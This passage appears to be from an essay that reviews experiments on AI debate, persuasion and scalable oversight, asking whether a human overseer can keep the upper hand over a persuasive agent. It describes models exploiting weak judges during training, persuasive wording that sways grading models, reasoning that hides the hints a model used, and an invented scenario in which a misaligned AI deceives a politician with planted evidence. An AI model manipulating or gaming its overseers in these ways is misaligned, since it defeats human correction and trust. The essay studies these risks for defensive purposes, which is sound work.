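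The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the single adviser about four months after they began collecting debates. Debate also did no better than a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used similar questions, and at each turn GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, from which a program picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. When other models judged, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

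Two later experiments used real-world questions on which judges already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but some of that rise may have been a return towards the 50% expected from guessing, since the judges began below it.

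| Experiment with human judges | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate led by 9 or 10 points each time, although the last experiment was so small that its gap, taken alone, could be due to chance. But in all four experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and a real agent might be right more often.

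The counts that Rahman and colleagues published show how much this matters. Judges ended up correct in 183 of the 218 sessions where the adviser was right (84%) and in 86 of the 230 where the adviser was wrong (37%). With an adviser who is right on a share *q* of claims, their expected accuracy is

84 × *q* + 37 × (1 − *q*)

When *q* is about 0.7, this passes the 70% the judges reached with debate. An honest adviser who knows the subject well would therefore have served these judges better than a debate. Debate helps most when the adviser is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often the adviser is wrong.

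Even among judges who started with the right answer, only 49.3% still gave it after a wrong adviser argued against it. Strong prior knowledge may offer some protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people of true and false answers equally well when those people had little initial confidence, but did relatively worse at arguing for falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. However, people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

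### Why an opponent can make persuasion useful

Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether more persuasive models make judges more accurate or less. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In one study, 20 debaters, made from four models with various methods of selecting and improving arguments, competed in a tournament. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. A 200-point lead in rating gives a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, and this advantage grew as their overall persuasiveness increased. Judges were therefore more accurate when they listened to more persuasive debaters.

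With single advisers, the result was the opposite. As advisers became more persuasive, their success rate rose more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones, and judges' accuracy fell. Similarly, Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz was largest when it argued for wrong answers. People already accept most right answers, so extra persuasive skill mainly leads them to accept more wrong ones.

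Another reason, Khan and colleagues suggest, is that developers have already trained their models to give correct answers, so the models have more to learn about defending incorrect ones. In a debate, a model that gets better at defending incorrect answers faces an opponent that has become just as skilled at finding flaws.

The judges could also rely on the quotations. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell. Hugh would need something similar, such as the booking software's error records.

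In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate more broadly, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and weaker models judged. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also beat the judge answering alone, though judges did best when they read the article themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, so the strong effect in the science-fiction stories may depend on the judge needing the debaters' evidence.

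They also considered advisers that defended the answer they thought correct, which is closer to how an agent would behave. The advisers chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as likely to accept an adviser's wrong choices as its right ones. In debate, they were much better at rejecting the wrong choices but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile if the verdicts are used in training, because approving an agent's mistakes trains it to repeat them.

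### Where debate fails

Debaters can also win with tricks of presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in detective mysteries with known solutions. In some debates, the researchers kept the evidence in the story the same but rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use professional-sounding jargon, contain logical fallacies, or exploit people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. Each of 369 people then read one debate and named the culprit.

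The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one of them. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge, so randomly chosen tricks might work less well. Since they instructed the debaters to use the tricks, the experiment doesn't show whether models would learn them in training.

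Speaking order mattered more. Judges named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An overseer could deal with this by having different judges read the same debate in different orders.

Judges also need enough ability to follow the argument. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, did better on its own than after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. People in the same study improved with debate, so results with weak model judges may be a poor guide to human overseers, and vice versa.

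*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped a weak judge model only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Models as assistants and judges

An overseer can also use a model as an assistant. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. The model made mistakes, but it wasn't trying to win anyone's approval. An assistant checking Arthur's proposal would have to withstand Arthur's arguments as well.

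Tests suggest that models are bad at resisting persuasion when they judge work. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive wording to incorrect solutions of mathematics problems, using seven techniques that appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. All 14 grading models were susceptible and often gave the solutions higher scores because of the wording. Warning the graders in their instructions only partly reduced the effect. Persuasion should be easier to resist in mathematics than in most subjects, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how it is described.

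Training makes this weakness more serious, because an agent rewarded by a model judge can search for whatever the judge gets wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited model judges of school mathematics when the judges had no special preparation. The solutions that fooled them were ordinary wrong ones that did not look like attacks.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could protect the judge during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the approval instead of a person. The experiment, at Google DeepMind, worked like this:

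1. A Gemini model wrote a solution to a hard mathematics problem.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, wrote an argument against the solution.
3. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

In a comparison run without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong answers past the judge. With the critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. Preserving accuracy may be more useful than raising the peak, because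 a developer who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its arguments grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. The researchers think debate training will probably end with the judge being fooled unless something restrains the debaters. They mention a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won votes with spurious objections.

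Adding more judges can help if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people who had watched a debate, giving more weight to the more confident verdicts. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest that human judges reached by any method in the study. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't improve accuracy further. Weighted voting didn't significantly improve the verdicts of model judges, even on panels of seven.

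When copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion made the larger panels more accurate. Hugh would do better to ask several different models than several copies of one.

Models can be better judges than people, though. Rahman and colleagues had model judges imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, these judges were right about 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

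### Shorter messages, more time and checkable evidence

Limiting length and speed was enough to remove the AI's lead over coached debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The debate studies also support limiting length. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument, partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments, and the mathematics experiment shows what can happen without a limit. But neither study shows how much a person's judgement would suffer without one.

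Hearing more of the conversation has helped judges less than one might expect. In 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, model judges did no better with three rounds of argument than with one. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. But judges can still stop too early. A third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded after debates came from judges who stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could answer their reasoning. An overseer might therefore hear one more reply whenever he changes his mind.

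What judges pay attention to also seems to matter. In the detective experiment, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may be better at solving mysteries anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest testing checklists like those proposed for courts, which would have a judge assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before reaching a verdict.

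An overseer could also approve only what he feels sure about, which works if his confidence reflects how likely he is to be right. In the quiz, talking to a single persuader made people more confident whether or not they were right. Rahman and colleagues found that debate did better than a single adviser. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, so with a single adviser they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

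Khan and colleagues found that keeping only verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. On the science topics used by Carro and colleagues, where judges knew less and had no verified quotations, a stricter cut-off of 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts, and 75% of those were right. Hugh could use such a rule and send everything else back for further checks, but on hard subjects that would be most of what Arthur proposes.

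### Labels, warnings and visible reasoning

Many proposals for regulating AI would require labels on AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether labels also make readers harder to persuade. People read messages about public policies, and each message was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot was as persuasive when it called itself an AI as when it posed as a teacher.

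Knowing that they are dealing with a machine could even make overseers easier to persuade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses the risk that evaluators wrongly defer to a system because they believe it knows more than they do.

A warning about a particular trick might work better than a general label. In the detective experiment, people who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only about 30% identified the right side, and the researchers asked them after they had reached a verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. People may also learn more from experience with one persuader than from a label, since quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the questions went on.

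One of Christiano's main hopes was that seeing the agent's reasoning would help the overseer, but developers have described models' written reasoning as useful but unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when its researchers slipped hints into questions, its models usually used the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The same year, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called such reasoning a fragile opportunity for oversight, because changes in training could make it less informative.

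### Oversight across a gap in ability

All these tests measure how well an aid works with the models available at the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates what happens as the capability gap between agents and overseers widens. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer model and a stronger model. Each model's Elo rating in the game depends on its general ability. The rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises steadily with ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

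Engels estimated these curves for four games: debate, the party game Mafia, in which hidden players deceive the others, a game about hiding a backdoor in computer code, and a wargame. Engels then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This resembles Christiano's plan to strengthen Hugh step by step.

When an overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor and 9.4% in the wargame. If its skill at a game matched its general ability point for point, the chess formula would give it a 9% chance in a direct contest, close to the results for the backdoor and the wargame. The same deficit seems to hurt the overseer much less in debate.

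Even so, oversight by debate would fail almost half the time. If an agent were two such gaps ahead, and the chance of success were the same and independent for each gap, oversight would succeed 0.517 × 0.517 ≈ 27% of the time. The success rates in the paper also fall as the overseen system gets stronger. These rates come from fitted curves and games between models, so they are only rough guides to how quickly oversight might weaken. The paper didn't measure how well a human judge would do across the same gap.

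## What do the experiments imply for the upper-hand claim?

Nobody has yet tested the upper-hand claim directly by having a person supervise a persuasive agent for months, so we have to infer how Hugh would do from studies of people in other roles. Some were paid to judge work, like the evaluators Wen and colleagues hired, but most were the targets of persuasion.

### How an overseer differs from a persuadee

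The last column of this table shows whether the experiments overstate or understate the risk that an agent talks its overseer into approving something bad.

| | Persuadee | Overseer | The risk in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to be right | Usually earns the same whatever they conclude | Answers for the result | Overstated, perhaps only a little |
| Expertise | Member of the public | May know the field | Overstated, except where the agent knows more |
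| Time | One conversation, often 7 to 14 minutes | Anything from hours to less than a second per decision | Overstated for a patient overseer, understated for a hurried one |
| Freedom to check | Very little | Records, tests and assistants | Overstated, if he checks |
| Repeated contact | A stranger, once per issue | The same agent for months | Unclear, possibly understated |
| Stakes | An opinion, a signature or a few pounds | Possibly serious and hard to reverse | Chance of a mistake probably overstated, cost understated |
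| What they judge | Mostly policies with no right answer | Proposals that work or fail | Overstated where he can test the proposal |
| Agent's attempts | One | As many as it can generate | Understated |

Wanting to be right protects people less than one might expect. The quiz takers could earn bonuses for accuracy, but Claude still led them to many wrong answers. Expertise also seems to help only a little, since the AI kept most of its lead over human persuaders when the people being persuaded knew the issue well.

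A bigger difference is that Hugh has more freedom to check claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the retitled revision of their study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain that their website disabled copying and pasting and ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes. A persuadee who doubted a claim had to retype it into a search engine and get back in time. Hugh can make Arthur wait a week, though whether he does depends on his workload.

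It also matters what Hugh is judging. Someone persuaded to change their mind about the pension age hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The hospital can find out whether the booking software loses appointments by running it alongside the old system for a month. Hugh doesn't have this protection when he can't test a proposal first, for example because the action is hard to reverse.

The effect of repeated contact is harder to assess. In the quiz, people who caught Claude making a false argument trusted it less afterwards. A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, makes a more worrying prediction. It argues that people will have good reasons to trust a powerful AI adviser that is usually right, so we shouldn't imagine its persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

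In the post's main example, a politician dismisses the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Staff remarks and a think-tank report seem to confirm this, but the AI has influenced those too. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI offers the weakest counterarguments available.

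The example is invented, but it fits Christiano's view that overseers sometimes have to approve an action because similar actions have worked out well before, and that an overseer who never reasoned this way would give up too much. An agent with a long record of good advice benefits from this reasoning. Experience with Arthur therefore protects Hugh if he can catch Arthur's mistakes, but may make him more vulnerable if Arthur is nearly always right.

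The experiments most clearly understate the risk in how many attempts they allow. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of their 19 models explicitly to persuade, but each participant heard one case for one position. An agent that Hugh rates every day can drop the proposals he dislikes and offer others. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, a defender of the approach conceded that even an unintelligent process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough.

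Most of Hugh's advantages in the table help him only if he uses them. If he approves proposals after a quick read, he is in much the same position as the people being persuaded in the experiments, except that he faces more attempts at persuasion.

### From a changed opinion to an approval

Changing Hugh's opinion helps Arthur only if Hugh then approves something he would otherwise have rejected. Approving is an action, and people don't always act on their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects from child poverty to facial recognition, while a control group chatted about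 a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant submitted their name and email address on the petition's website.

The conversations averaged about seven minutes. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People were also more likely to direct money to the organisation behind the petition than to another charity, by 11.3 and 6.1 points.

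Models can therefore get people to act, but the instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. The two approaches raised signatures by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, supplying facts raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised them by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

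Hackenburg and colleagues also compared effects on opinions with effects on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. With 15 and 8 data points, the standard 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link would fit the data. They also compare ways of persuading rather than individual people, so they don't show that someone whose opinion changed was no more likely to sign. The comparison between instructions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

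In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures rose mostly among people who did. This may be the most useful finding for an overseer. Suppose Hugh likes the look of the booking software but wants to see its error records before he signs. Arthur only has to get him to sign today, not change his opinion of the software. Limiting how many claims Arthur can make might do little to prevent this, since facts about the issue gave models no advantage in getting people to act.

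How far the petition experiments apply to Hugh depends on what counts as his approval. Christiano's Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating, which is more like an opinion. When an agent waits for a person to click a button, approval is an action, so the petition experiments are a closer match. But signing a petition takes little effort and the signer shares responsibility with many others, whereas Hugh's approval would start the plan and he would have to answer for it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to decisions with higher stakes.

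### The case that people have already lost

Oversight by approval needs a person to read an agent's case and rate it, which is also what someone being persuaded does. If Hugh is in that position, his experience with human advocates has prepared him for less persuasive opponents than Arthur, because the AI in the expert study was more persuasive than world-champion debaters and professional canvassers.

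The people being persuaded also barely noticed when claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues add in their revised paper that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims did (an R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Hugh might therefore feel well informed after a misleading briefing.

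Nobody seems to have published the argument that these experiments refute Christiano's claim. Hackenburg and colleagues come close when they warn that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test auditors. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is more pessimistic, arguing that a powerful AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as an adviser's betrayal, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. It relies mainly on reasoning about trust and incentives, and for most of the argument it assumes that training can't easily make the AI honest and that different AIs collude.

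An older version of the argument does not rely on experiments. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that an agent searching for the plan with the highest approval would find one whose description brainwashes Hugh. Someone replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences of actions at once, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes them.

The experiments leave a gap in the case for the upper-hand claim. The debaters and canvassers competed with the AI to persuade a third person, whereas Hugh has to judge whether Arthur's proposal is good. He could lose every debate with Arthur and still check the error records. The expert study shows that AI is a stronger advocate than people are, but not how well a judge with time and evidence could resist it.

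Participants in a discussion of informed oversight drew a similar distinction. One suggested lobbying as a real-life example of an agent finding plans that look good to its overseer. Another replied that a lobbyist knows more than the politician and has more time for the issue, whereas Christiano's overseer is supposed to see everything the agent sees and have more computing power. The people being persuaded in the experiments were in the politician's position, as are many people who review the work of AI systems today. The experiments are a serious warning for those reviewers, but much weaker evidence against the kind of overseer Christiano describes.

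### If Hugh gave way as often as the persuadees

In the expert study's most alarming result, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who discussed it with the various groups of human persuaders. If Hugh behaved like these opponents, and Arthur could argue with him about every rejection, Hugh would reverse 48 of every 100 rejections.

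Arthur would not have caused all of those reversals, because some people give a different answer when asked twice. The main text of the paper doesn't report how many opponents in the control group changed sides, but we can still put limits on the AI's contribution. If nobody would have changed sides without persuasion, the AI caused all 48 reversals in 100. If everyone who changed sides with a human persuader would have done so anyway, the AI caused only the difference between its reversals and the humans', which Hackenburg and colleagues estimate at 16.5 points (interval 12.9 to 20.1). The AI's actual contribution is between these limits, since the human persuaders did change opinions on average.

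Suppose that Arthur submits 60 good proposals and 40 bad ones, and that Hugh would sort them perfectly if Arthur never argued with him. If Arthur persuades him to reverse 48% of his rejections, Hugh approves about 19 bad proposals, which make up 24% of his approvals. If Arthur persuades him to reverse 16.5%, Hugh approves about 7 bad proposals, or 10% of his approvals.

Quiz takers accepted Claude's wrong answers, and programmers accepted a trained model's wrong programs, about as often as these opponents changed sides. Both groups did this even though they could earn more by being right. Unlike the opponents, though, most of them hadn't already rejected the answer or the program.

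The 48% does not predict how often Arthur would change Hugh's mind. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale presumably counted as converted, but an overseer who rejected a proposal because he found a fault in it is more firmly opposed than someone at 45. Hugh may also require more than mild support before he approves anything. Changing sides on a policy question may be reasonable, and some of Hugh's rejections could be mistakes that Arthur is right to challenge. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which a developer may not do.

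The real figure could also be higher. If Arthur could argue for a rejected proposal again, and each attempt had the same 48% chance, only 27 of 100 rejections would stand after two attempts and 14 after three. This overstates the effect of repetition, because people who hold out the first time are probably harder to persuade. But it shows why an overseer might want a rule against reopening a rejection without new evidence.

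### What Hugh would say on reflection

Another response is that the experiments measure the wrong thing, because someone who reports a changed opinion after 14 minutes with a fluent AI is a poor stand-in for the imagined Hugh, who has hours to think and assistants to help him. On this view, the present Hugh would also reject a plan to manipulate him.

Defenders of the claim can add that a model able to persuade people won't necessarily try to. Researchers told the models to persuade, and Arthur has no such instruction. Models also differ in how willingly they follow one. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories. A very persuasive agent that doesn't try to mislead Hugh would be safer than a less persuasive one that does.

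The argument about reflection comes from Christiano's essay and the one about manipulation from Byrnes and Demski, but none of them was responding to these experiments. Nobody seems to have set out the complete reply. It is a good defence of the design Christiano had in mind, but real systems have trouble matching that design.

The main difficulty is obtaining the prediction. Readers of the proposal have pointed out that an approval-directed agent has to learn or be given a definition of considering something at length and a model of the person doing it. If developers train the predictor on ratings from people who have just read the agent's arguments, it will learn to predict the ratings of people the agent has persuaded. Also, even an imagined Hugh with hours to think can't weigh a fact that only Arthur knows.

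It is an open question whether reflection undoes persuasion. The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within months, perhaps because people had time to think, but perhaps only because they forgot the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that opinions formed without careful thought tend to fade faster, and they thought the AI's long, rapid messages might have given people less chance to think critically. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did, but they lasted at least as well. These results don't support the idea that calm reflection protects people better from an AI than from a human advocate.

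The argument about disposition is also weak. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training for approval made models better at defending wrong answers without any instruction to mislead. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent has no tendency to persuade its judges just because nobody told it to persuade them.

### Limits, checks and help that keeps pace

The experiments also suggest a conditional version of the claim, that an overseer can keep judging a persuasive agent correctly if he limits how much it writes, sticks to questions he can check, and has help that improves as the agent does. Each part has some support. Slowing the AI down removed its lead over coached debaters, instructing GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories, and debate made human judges more accurate.

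Several researchers argue for parts of this position, though nobody seems to have combined them into one set of conditions for the upper-hand claim. Farquhar and colleagues match the size of each step to what the overseer can evaluate, and Christiano relies on the overseer getting stronger. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* lists practical measures of the same kind, including setting up AIs with conflicting goals to report each other's lies, keeping a government's AI systems from sharing one large memory, and having outside researchers publicize cases where models lie. It expresses doubt that any of these clearly solves the problem.

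These limits protect Hugh only partly. After the slowdown, the AI still moved opinions about as much as the coached debaters, who moved them 9.7 points. An agent held to the level of an elite debater is still a very good advocate, and Hugh may face it many times a day. The petition experiments also suggest that a limit on length may protect Hugh's opinions more than his decisions about what to sign.

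Checking is also limited, because people need an AI's judgement most on questions they can't easily check. An overseer who sticks to checkable questions gives up much of what the agent could do for him. Help that keeps pace with the agent may not be enough either, since Engels's estimates suggest that even debate would fail about half the time against a much more capable agent.

Competition also creates pressure to relax the limits. The forum post argues that people who distrust capable AIs will move more slowly than those who trust them and be overtaken. The post gives no data for this, but it is a reasonable worry for any organisation that pays for review by the hour. Even so, the conditional version fits the evidence better than the claim that overseers have already lost or the claim that the experiments don't concern them. Under the conditional version, an organisation has to keep paying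 for the upper hand, whereas Christiano hoped that much of it would come from how the agent chooses its actions.

### Which conditions the evidence strains

The experiments cast the most doubt on one of the four conditions behind the upper-hand claim, that the overseer rates proposals by merit. People's opinions shifted with the number of claims they heard, presentation tricks swayed readers of the detective debates, and paid evaluators accepted more wrong work from models trained for approval. These experiments differ in their tasks, participants and models, so a flaw in any one of them wouldn't explain the pattern. An overseer with the evidence at hand may still be able to judge proposals by merit, since debate judges did well when a program marked genuine quotations.

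The persuasion experiments offer almost no evidence about the effect of seeing the agent's reasoning. The people being persuaded saw only messages, and in the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told every persuading model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. People might have resisted better if they had seen that instruction, but models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers.

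The experiments also mostly don't test the condition that the overseer is more capable than the agent, because the people being persuaded had no assistants, no special computers and only a few minutes. An unaided person probably can't meet that condition for long as models improve. Hugh would then depend on help from other models, and the models that graded mathematics could be swayed by persuasive wording.

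The evidence is mixed on whether overseers can keep pace with agents. The jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o suggests that an agent can change faster than its overseers expect. But more persuasive debaters made judges clearly more accurate in experiments by Khan and colleagues, and slightly more accurate in those by Kenton and colleagues, so some kinds of help for overseers may improve along with the agent.

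Strengthening the overseer also creates an opportunity for manipulation. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that a manipulator could persuade Hugh to hand over the role, and suggested requiring an outside observer to approve any change of overseer. The reader added that this would not fully solve the problem, since a manipulator could target the observer too, though deceiving several people is harder than deceiving one.
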